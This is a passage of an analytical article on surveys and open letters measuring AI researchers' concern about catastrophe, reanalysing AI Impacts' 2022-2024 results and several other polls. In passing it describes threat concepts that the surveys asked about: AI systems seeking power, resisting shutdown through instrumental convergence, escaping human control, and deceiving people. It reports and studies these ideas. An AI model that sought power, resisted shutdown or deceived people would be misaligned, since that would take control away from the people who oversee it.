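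Other researchers objected to the pause letter for a different reason. Its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who condemned the letter as fearmongering, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They refused to sign it, but they were still concerned about AI because they thought it was already doing serious harm.

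### Why ordinary signers signed the pause letter

The pause letter asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, create nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". A person could have signed because of any one of these worries.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper they wrote for a course, they emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signers with links to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They spoke to 21 people and collected the other answers through online forms.

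Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market. Another signer had not read the whole letter. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor in a psychiatry department, hoped the letter would help companies justify being cautious.

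They mostly feared more immediate harms, including disinformation, fraud, job losses, weapons, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, complained that AI developers were releasing products in a way no civil engineer would release a bridge. Like Russell, he worried that AI systems would follow their instructions too literally. He later also signed the extinction statement. James Koppel, a software specialist and one of the few whose main concern was existential risk, thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

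The study has not been peer reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an exceptionally small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". They approached only early signers, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had contacted personally. These signers may differ from the tens of thousands who added their names online. Some interviewees did not work in machine learning. Even so, the interviews show that a signature on the pause letter is weak evidence that the signer feared extinction. They do not show why people signed the extinction statement, which came out after the interviews.

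The Center for AI Safety's statement was narrower than the pause letter. It covered only the risk of extinction, which it set alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had kept the statement to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about specific risks or remedies could all sign it. Anyone who signed it must at least have thought the risk of extinction worth reducing, so it is better evidence of concern about catastrophe than the pause letter.

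### What the signatures can and cannot measure

Neither organisation published a count of the machine learning researchers among its signers. Two days after Bengio signed, the Future of Life Institute reported that its signers included more than 1,500 professors, of any subject, and more than 1,800 chief executives. The letter's total is also uncertain, since its web page shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec put the number above 50,000 within two months. Early on, people added false names to the list. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported this, and also that some real signers backed away from the letter.

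The Center for AI Safety checked the signers of its *Statement on AI Risk* by email or personal contact. Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers at the launch. The statement's web page displays 50 names and labels 30 of them "AI Scientists", including Hassabis and Amodei, who run companies. The Center chose which names to display, and they include Bill Gates and a US congressman, so these 50 don't show what proportion of all the signers were researchers.

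Even an exact count of signers would not show what share of the field was worried. Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 authors for their 2023 survey, which gives a rough measure of the field's size. *AI's top research conference morphed into a recruiting extravaganza* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives another, putting attendance at NeurIPS in December 2023 at more than 16,000. If all the signers had come from Grace's list, the 350 who signed the extinction statement would have been 1.6% of it, and the 31,810 who signed the pause letter would have been 146%. A share of 146% is impossible, and 1.6% is much too low to be the share of researchers who were worried, judging by AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

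The share of researchers who chose to sign the extinction statement cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many had the chance to sign and decided whether to do so. The statement went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. A researcher at a small university who was just as worried as the signatories may never have heard of it before it appeared in the news.

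The people who saw the statement also chose whether to sign it. Suppose 10,000 researchers see a letter. It gets 200 signatures if 500 of them are worried and 40% of those sign, or if 4,000 are worried and 5% of those sign. A later letter could therefore collect more names because more researchers had become worried, or because the same worried people had become more willing to sign.

The Center was trying to make experts more willing to speak publicly. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that experts took severe risks seriously, so that each would know that the others were worried and that the others knew it too. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. He thought that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He had a reason to say so because he headed an organisation that campaigns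 on the issue, but the anonymous answers from 2022 support him.

Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March, when he still worked at Google, but two months later he was the most famous signer of the extinction statement. He says he changed his mind about the dangers of AI in the months before he left Google, so anyone using the letter's signatures to find worried researchers would probably have missed him.

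## The surveys of October 2023 and December 2024

AI Impacts opened its third survey on 5 October 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out and four months after the extinction statement. The survey was anonymous and went to researchers who had never seen the statement as well as to those who had read it and not signed. On the chance of catastrophe, their answers were no gloomier than those from 2022, and by some measures they were calmer, which suggests that the year's events had not frightened the field. The rise that newspapers reported came in the next survey, in December 2024, and it is a good deal smaller than a jump from 5% to 10% suggests.

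In 2023 AI Impacts received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those it reached. In 2024 it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to Portfolio. Nearly a quarter of those replies came from the people it had invited by mistake, so the true response rate is close to 10% only if those people replied about as often as everyone else. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues where it finds names.

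AI Impacts kept almost all its questions identical from 2016 to 2023, so its surveys from those years can be compared. Most of the figures in this table up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has an even chance | 2061 | 2059 or 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
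| Year by which all occupations have an even chance of being automatable | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Value question, chance of "extremely bad" | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% | Not in Portfolio's account |
| Extinction question, general version | Not asked | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Want more safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
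| Prefer "much slower" progress | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 9% |

Grace and colleagues give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2060, while Portfolio gives 2059, a difference too small to affect the argument here. AI Impacts has since changed its methods, which may explain the discrepancy. *Reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* introduces Tom Adamczewski's report for AI Impacts, which reanalyzes the 2023 data with revised methods and open code.

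### Earlier dates for HLMI in 2023

The largest change in 2023 was in the forecast dates for HLMI. Whichever wording of the question respondents get, they give three points, each a year paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but it moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

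Chance differences in who replied are very unlikely to explain the shift. Grace and colleagues calculate that, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, a shift this large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand tries. The other wording of the question always produces later dates, but the 2023 respondents who got it still put the 50% chance 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave on average.

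The date for automating every occupation also moved, from 2164 to 2116. Nobody has a good explanation of why this date is some 70 years later than the one for automating every task, since jobs consist of tasks. So neither date is worth much as a forecast, but both moved earlier.

Expectations for particular tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, respondents expected them one year sooner than before, though they expected 11 of the 32 later. Part of the reason is that respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left little room for a shift of 13 years. Even so, ChatGPT may have changed people's general sense of how far away human-level AI was more than it changed their detailed forecasts.

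### The estimates of catastrophe did not rise

Hinton and Bengio had both cited their shorter timelines as a reason for alarm. If other researchers had reasoned the same way, a 13-year drop in the field's timelines should have made them more afraid.

AI Impacts asks every respondent the value question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. With samples of that size, random variation in who replied would produce a ten-point gap less than once in ten thousand times. This fall is statistically clearer than any later change in the estimates of catastrophe.

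One weakness of the comparison is that about a quarter of the 2022 respondents didn't answer the value question, against 3% in 2023. If those people were less concerned than the rest, the 2022 figures were too high. But for the true 2022 share giving 10% or more to be as low as 38%, no more than about 12 of the 179 people who didn't answer could have held that view, which seems unlikely. The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 do not explain the fall either, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the whole sample.

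The average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, so I would not call the 2023 respondents more optimistic on this evidence. They gave more probability to the outcomes in between. Still, 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good future and an extremely bad one. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

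The answers to the three versions of the extinction question in 2023 were as follows.

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The counts and shares are from Grace and colleagues. The mean for the general version is from Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the researchers' raw answers with those of chatbots. A reader quotes the mean for the loss-of-control version in a comment under AI Impacts' summary of the survey. The mean for the 100-year version is from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

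These means are much higher than the 9% from the value question, although almost everyone answered both. The format is a likely reason. On the value question, respondents divide 100 points among five outcomes, so each point for catastrophe must be taken from a better outcome. The extinction question has a single blank, so a higher answer doesn't require lowering another. The most worried respondents probably gave higher answers there as a result, which would raise the mean a lot and the median hardly at all. "The average researcher's estimate" for 2023 could therefore be anything from 9% to 19%, depending on which question a writer chooses.

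### Beliefs that stayed the same

The usual arguments for AI catastrophe depend on more than the early arrival of machines that can do everything a person can do. The 2023 survey provides some evidence on whether researchers accepted the further steps in those arguments.

Many of those who fear AI expect an "intelligence explosion", in which machines take over research, including research on AI, and so improve faster and faster. AI Impacts described a version of this in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the typical respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after HLMI, the same as in 2016, and a 60% chance that it would be thirty years after HLMI, up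 from 50% in 2016.

Another step in the argument is that AI systems would seek power, as Hinton had warned. In 2023 AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each one. The median respondent gave at least even odds to every trait except "take actions to attain power". The question was new, so it isn't known whether researchers would have thought this more or less likely a year earlier.

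Of the respondents, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. A researcher could hold this view, expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2040s, and still reasonably keep her estimate of extinction at 5%, because a system that people cannot understand does not necessarily seek power.

The survey also asked to what extent concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% of those who got the question answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", down from 59% the year before. The question did not specify whose concerns, and most respondents may have had the general public in mind. Still, a majority gave these answers in October 2023 even though two of the most cited computer scientists in the world had been voicing such concerns for months.

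### Higher estimates in December 2024

AI Impacts ran its next survey fourteen months later, about the same interval as between the previous two. The forecast for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the forecast for the automation of all occupations moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. Portfolio points out that respondents put an even chance of HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 are a change in the forecast.

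This time, estimates of the chance of catastrophe went up. On the general version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio also combines the answers to all three versions, which came from 1,489 people. Their mean estimate was 18.2%; 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the same 1,489 people.

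Timelines and estimates of risk did not move together. In the earlier interval, researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of risk did not rise. In the later interval, the forecasts moved another five years earlier and the estimates rose somewhat. The public letters and the first warnings from Hinton and Bengio also came in the earlier interval. If the events of spring 2023 explain the later rise, their effect took more than a year to appear.

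By December 2024, researchers could also look up what their colleagues thought, because Grace and colleagues had released the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024. Anyone who remembered the median of 5% might have been drawn towards it. But the abstract of the final version also includes the finding that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and anyone who remembered that might have been drawn towards 10%. I don't see a way to tell which effect was stronger, or whether either occurred.

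In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania reads the 2024 answers mainly as a sign of disagreement. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more, some as much as 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That seems about right for the level of risk, and this disagreement is also why the choice between a median and a mean matters so much in judging whether concern has grown.

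### Why the median doubled

Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for a long time while opinions shift, and then jump to 10%. One commenter on AI Impacts' summary guessed that many people use 5% to mean "small chance, don't know".

In the 2023 survey, 47% of the people who got the general version of the question gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Of those who got the loss-of-control version, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share answering at least 10% thus doubled the median. If about 40 of the 1,321 people who answered the general version had written 10% instead of 5%, the 2023 median would already have been 10%, and newspapers would not have reported a rise in 2026.

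The table shows 100 invented researchers whose median, mean, spread and share at 10% or above match the real 2023 answers to the general version of the question. It then shows the effect on the group when four of them move from 5% to 10% and the other 96 keep their answers.

| Answer | Researchers at first | After four change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 23 | 19 |
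| 10% | 21 | 25 |
| 25% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 7 | 7 |
| **Gave at least 10%** | 47% | 51% |
| **Median** | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 16.2% | 16.4% |

In the invented group, the median doubles but the mean rises by only 0.2 points. The real survey's mean rose by 2.1 points, so a few people moving from 5% to 10% cannot explain the whole increase. Some higher estimates must have risen too, or more people with high estimates must have replied. In the invented group, six people moving from 50% to 80% would raise the mean to 18.2%, almost the real 2024 figure, without changing the median.

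The mean is distorted too, because the 17 invented researchers who answer 50% or 80% account for about two thirds of it, though they are only a sixth of the group. A mean of 18% therefore does not imply that the typical researcher puts the chance of disaster near 18%.

### How strong the evidence for a rise is

The mean could also have risen by chance. AI Impacts invited everyone it could find in both years, but only some replied, and a different few hundred replies would have given a slightly different mean. The size of this chance variation depends on the number of answers and how widely they spread. For the general version in 2023, Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 points, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

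The luck in a mean is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For 2023 that is 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or 0.63 points. For 2024 Portfolio has the mean but not the standard deviation, and it has the number of answers only for the three versions together. Suppose that the spread was the same as before and that half of the 1,489 people got the general version, as in 2023. That makes about 745 answers and an uncertainty of 0.84 points. To find the uncertainty in the difference between the two means, one squares both numbers, adds them and takes the square root:

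√(0.63² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.05

The rise of 2.1 points is twice its standard error, which puts it at the edge of statistical significance by the usual convention. If opinion in the field had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The data are consistent with a true rise of anywhere from almost nothing to about four points.

The result depends on the assumption about how many people got the general version.

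| Answers to the general version in 2024 | Uncertainty in the difference | How often luck alone gives such a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 372 (a quarter of the total) | 1.35 points | 12% |
| 745 (half, as in 2023) | 1.05 points | 5% |
| 1,489 (all of them) | 0.87 points | 2% |

The last row is impossible, since some people got the other versions, but it gives an upper limit on the strength of the evidence. Even with every answer counted, the means would provide only decent evidence. That evidence would be weaker still if answers varied more in 2024 than in 2023.

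A better test combines the three versions and compares the share of people who gave at least 10%, which a few answers of 90% cannot distort. Weighting the three 2023 shares by the number of answers gives 46.5%, against 51% in 2024. With 2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 200, or about one time in 30 if rounding in the published percentages exaggerated the gap as much as it could. Giving each version equal weight changes the 2023 share only to 46.3%, so it makes little difference whether AI Impacts divided people among the versions in the same proportions as before.

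The people who replied in 2024 probably did differ from those who replied in 2023, but the difference was too small to call a doubling of concern. The groups differed at the 10% line by about one respondent in 22. The mean rose by 2.1 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. That rise is smaller than the 3.2-point gap between the general and loss-of-control versions in the 2023 survey, and smaller than the five-point drop in the mean on the value question the year before.

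These calculations account only for sampling error. If the 10% who replied in 2024 were a more worried part of the field than the 15% who replied in 2023, a larger sample would not have corrected the bias.

A 2024 result for the value question, on which estimates fell clearly in 2023, would help a good deal in judging whether concern has really risen since. If the 2024 mean were back near 14%, the 2023 fall would look like a temporary dip or a quirk of one sample, and the case for a real rise since then would be much stronger. If it were still near 9%, the rise on the extinction question would look more like an effect of which respondents got which question and how they rounded their answers.

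### What the respondents wanted done

Support for more safety research grew substantially before ChatGPT but has hardly changed since. It was 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, and two-point differences could easily be due to chance. About a third of respondents wanted "much more" in both 2022 and 2023. Support may have had little room left to grow, because some of the remaining 30% think society already does enough, and governments and companies did start spending more on safety in those years.

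Researchers also did not become more worried about the eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought so about the manipulation of public opinion. In 2024 the figures were 83% and 77%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using it to control their people, and growing inequality each drew this level of concern from 71% to 73% of researchers in 2023 and 69% to 72% in 2024. These declines are tiny and may mean nothing, but if the field had become more alarmed in general, one would expect increases.

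Two of the scenarios involve a powerful AI with the wrong goals, the danger that Hinton and Bengio had in mind. In 2024, 46% and 43% of respondents thought these deserved substantial or extreme concern, far fewer than for deepfakes. The figures are also lower than the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. Unless the randomly chosen groups differed a lot, some researchers must see at least a 10% chance of such an outcome without rating an AI with the wrong goals as a substantial concern. They may expect the disaster to come from people misusing AI, or to happen after the thirty years that the scenarios cover. Or they may have written 10% without much thought, and their answer about concern, which needs no number, is closer to what they feel.

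Respondents were almost evenly divided on the pace of progress. In 2023, 39% chose faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option nearest to what the pause letter had asked for half a year earlier. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Those figures add up to 97%, a larger shortfall than rounding should cause, so one of them may be slightly wrong.

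About the same share of respondents as before wanted slower progress, but more of them wanted it to be much slower. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, while the share who chose "somewhat slower" fell from 30% to about 25%. If at least 500 people answered the question in each survey, chance alone would produce the rise from 5% to 9% only about one time in 80. Support for faster progress fell by about five points.

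## Other polls of AI researchers since 2023

Some researchers think ESPAI exaggerates the field's fears by asking directly about human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

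Several other groups have polled AI researchers since 2023, mostly with questions that do not mention extinction. Their results are a useful check on how worried the field is, but much less useful for judging whether it has become more worried, because almost all of these groups ran their poll only once.

### An open question about worry

The largest of these polls comes from a team in the department of science and technology studies at University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 126 of the 3,718 answers (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

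The team ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024, between ESPAI's waves of October 2023 and December 2024. They took 43,325 papers from the AI sections of a large online preprint archive, listed their 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They offered no payment. They report that 7.6% responded, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, from about 4% of the people they invited.

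This group is broader than ESPAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, and respondents did not need to have published at a leading conference. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

The team tried sorting the answers with software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the categorizing, describes a summer spent reading thousands of answers and concludes that researchers' worries are far more immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. Karanam also acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

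The team ended up with 51 categories, and splitting a subject into more categories made each one's share smaller. At least five of the categories concern advanced AI that escapes human control or leaves people powerless.

| Category | Share of answers | The kind of answer it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People let AI make important decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests |
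| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and people are not ready for it |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans lose power as AI becomes more capable |

These shares add up to 12.0%, but some people may appear in more than one row, because the team could put an answer in up to three categories. For another subject, the team combined categories and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares for those four add up to 26.8%, so counting each answer once lowered the total by only about two points. If the overlap is similarly small here, roughly one researcher in ten named a danger from advanced AI as their main worry.

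That count may be too high, because a person who writes only "AGI" may not be thinking of a catastrophe, but it is about three times the figure in the paper's abstract. Some of the 10.6% who named malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered viruses, but Karanam says few respondents described a specific misuse.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how AI's risks compare with its benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier government survey. Among the researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. This group was more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

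The team set out to correct a public debate dominated by a few famous people. When they published their first results, Tech Brew (2025) quoted their complaint that the range of researchers' views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". That aim may help explain why the abstract gives the 3% but not the 4% who worried about alignment and control, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

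### How 3% and half can both be true

In ESPAI's 2024 survey, about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. This is compatible with only 3% of the field worrying about it most, because one question measures how likely researchers think such an outcome is and the other measures whether it is their top concern.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, which puts her in ESPAI's worried half. She is also certain that people are using AI to spread disinformation today. If asked for the one thing that worries her most, she may well write "disinformation", and both answers would be honest, because disinformation is already happening while extinction is uncertain and perhaps decades away.

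The open question also asked each person to name only one main worry. The most common category, malicious use, drew 10.6% of answers, and existential risk came sixteenth. People who named something else could still be worried about malicious use. If the two samples held similar views, about one in fifteen of the people who see at least a 10% chance of extinction would name existential risk as their main worry.

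People also name different worries when they choose from a list. O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same respondents to pick from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and the three most popular choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But when respondents described their main worry in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Some worries about cybercrime were probably counted under malicious use, but the low figure for privacy is harder to explain that way. Much of the gap must come from asking for one worry instead of several, and from not offering a list.

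Dietterich's objection applies to closed questions like ESPAI's, which offer a fixed choice or ask for a number. A researcher who has never considered extinction must still give an answer, and the question itself implies that the danger is worth estimating. AI Impacts, which has published a response on the methods of both surveys, points out that its 2023 respondents gave similar answers to four different questions about extinction or comparable outcomes. The wording of any one question is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But all four questions mention extinction, so the similar answers don't show what respondents would have said unprompted.

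Open questions have the opposite weakness. A person who answers "jobs" may still be concerned about extinction. The 3% is good evidence that catastrophe is not the first concern most researchers think of, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

The two figures can't be compared to show a trend. Comparing ESPAI's 2023 result with the 3% from the summer of 2024 would suggest a collapse in concern, and adding ESPAI's 2024 result would suggest a huge recovery five months later. A second round of the open question could show whether catastrophe had moved up researchers' list of worries, but the London team has published only one round.

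### Polls that did not ask about extinction

AAAI published a survey in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, wrote the report. AIhub (2025) reports that it covers 17 topics and draws on answers from 475 researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

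O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and that 77% would prioritise AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

The first result bears on Bengio's alarm, which came partly from seeing how much GPT-4 had improved, apparently just from more computing power and data. A researcher who thinks this method will stop producing such gains has less reason to expect superhuman machines soon, and so less reason to fear them yet, though she may still expect them eventually by some other method. The second result is weaker evidence, because even someone with no fear of catastrophe could prefer an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

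The 475 respondents also did not all answer every question, because they chose which topics to comment on. Only 36% of them, about 170 people, chose the topic covered in the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the percentages above describe fewer than 200 people who were interested enough in AGI to pick it.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 1,013 people it called AI experts in April 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Pew asked respondents how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, and that the experts were more optimistic than the public. Both groups wanted more regulation, but this is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, since people can want regulation because of privacy, jobs or fraud.

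Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard asked 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public about AI's risks and benefits, then used a statistical method to group people who answered similarly. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. This fits ESPAI's finding that most researchers give some probability to both an extremely good future and an extremely bad one. A poll that asks only whether people are optimistic can therefore miss much of their concern. Bao's team wrote only to corresponding authors, the people named on articles as contacts for readers, and got a response rate of about 8%, similar to the London survey's.

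These pollsters have mostly used the big machine learning conferences to find researchers to poll. Opinion at the conferences themselves is harder to measure. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body that promotes computing research, held roundtables with researchers around the AAAI conference of early 2025. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) attributes its ideas to its authors rather than to the people they spoke with, so it does not measure opinion at the meeting.

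For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. They recruited some of the participants through conference workshops. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

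Eight of the 25 interviewees came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. Seven had written papers on the subject, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The 80% therefore describes people whose work already involved thinking about self-improving AI, and the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. The interviews are useful because people explained their views. Their most frequent concerns were that power would become concentrated among a few people and that AI progress would speed up out of public view, which are different from the fear that AI will turn against its makers.

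### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Severin Field, the first author of that interview study, had earlier emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). It received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. An AI safety research fellowship funded the work, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

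Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people generally exaggerate the risk.

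The headline 77% therefore shows less alarm than it seems to, because it measures support for a professional norm.

Field also asked how well respondents knew four AI safety concepts. One of them, instrumental convergence, is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves from shutdown. This is close to Hinton's argument that AI systems would seek control because it helps with almost any goal. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew the concept well or fairly well.

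People who knew these ideas were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting it.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. A handful of safety researchers may also account for much of the pattern. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, and they were far more worried than anyone else. None of the seven can have agreed with the statement about turning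 AI off. If all seven also knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. With about 18 people left in that group, chance could explain the remaining gap to 41%.

Even if the correlation is solid, the causation could run the other way, since people who fear AI read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary more than people who find the subject silly do. An experiment within the survey gives some evidence about the direction. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four passages, then asked for their ratings again. The passages were Stuart Russell's account of the risk, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid story about the near future, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, and a news article that avoided the subject. Respondents liked Russell's best. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish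 from chance.

If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a good short explanation to have more effect than that. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire, about 22 for each passage. The study leaves open whether people who learned the arguments properly would change their minds. It also had no earlier round, so it cannot show whether familiarity had spread since 2023.

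### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Two larger exercises gave much higher probabilities of disaster than ESPAI has ever reported, mainly because they used a much lower threshold for disaster. Their participants are also a more mixed group than authors at machine learning conferences.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. The University of Queensland (2026), which ran the study with a research group at MIT, describes the experts as coming from industry, academia, government and the community. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Changes between rounds show experts responding to their peers over a short period, not how opinion in the field has changed over the years.

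The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons, and estimated how severe the harm from each would be over the next five years. For 18 of them, they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm came from misuse, accident or the AI's own goals.

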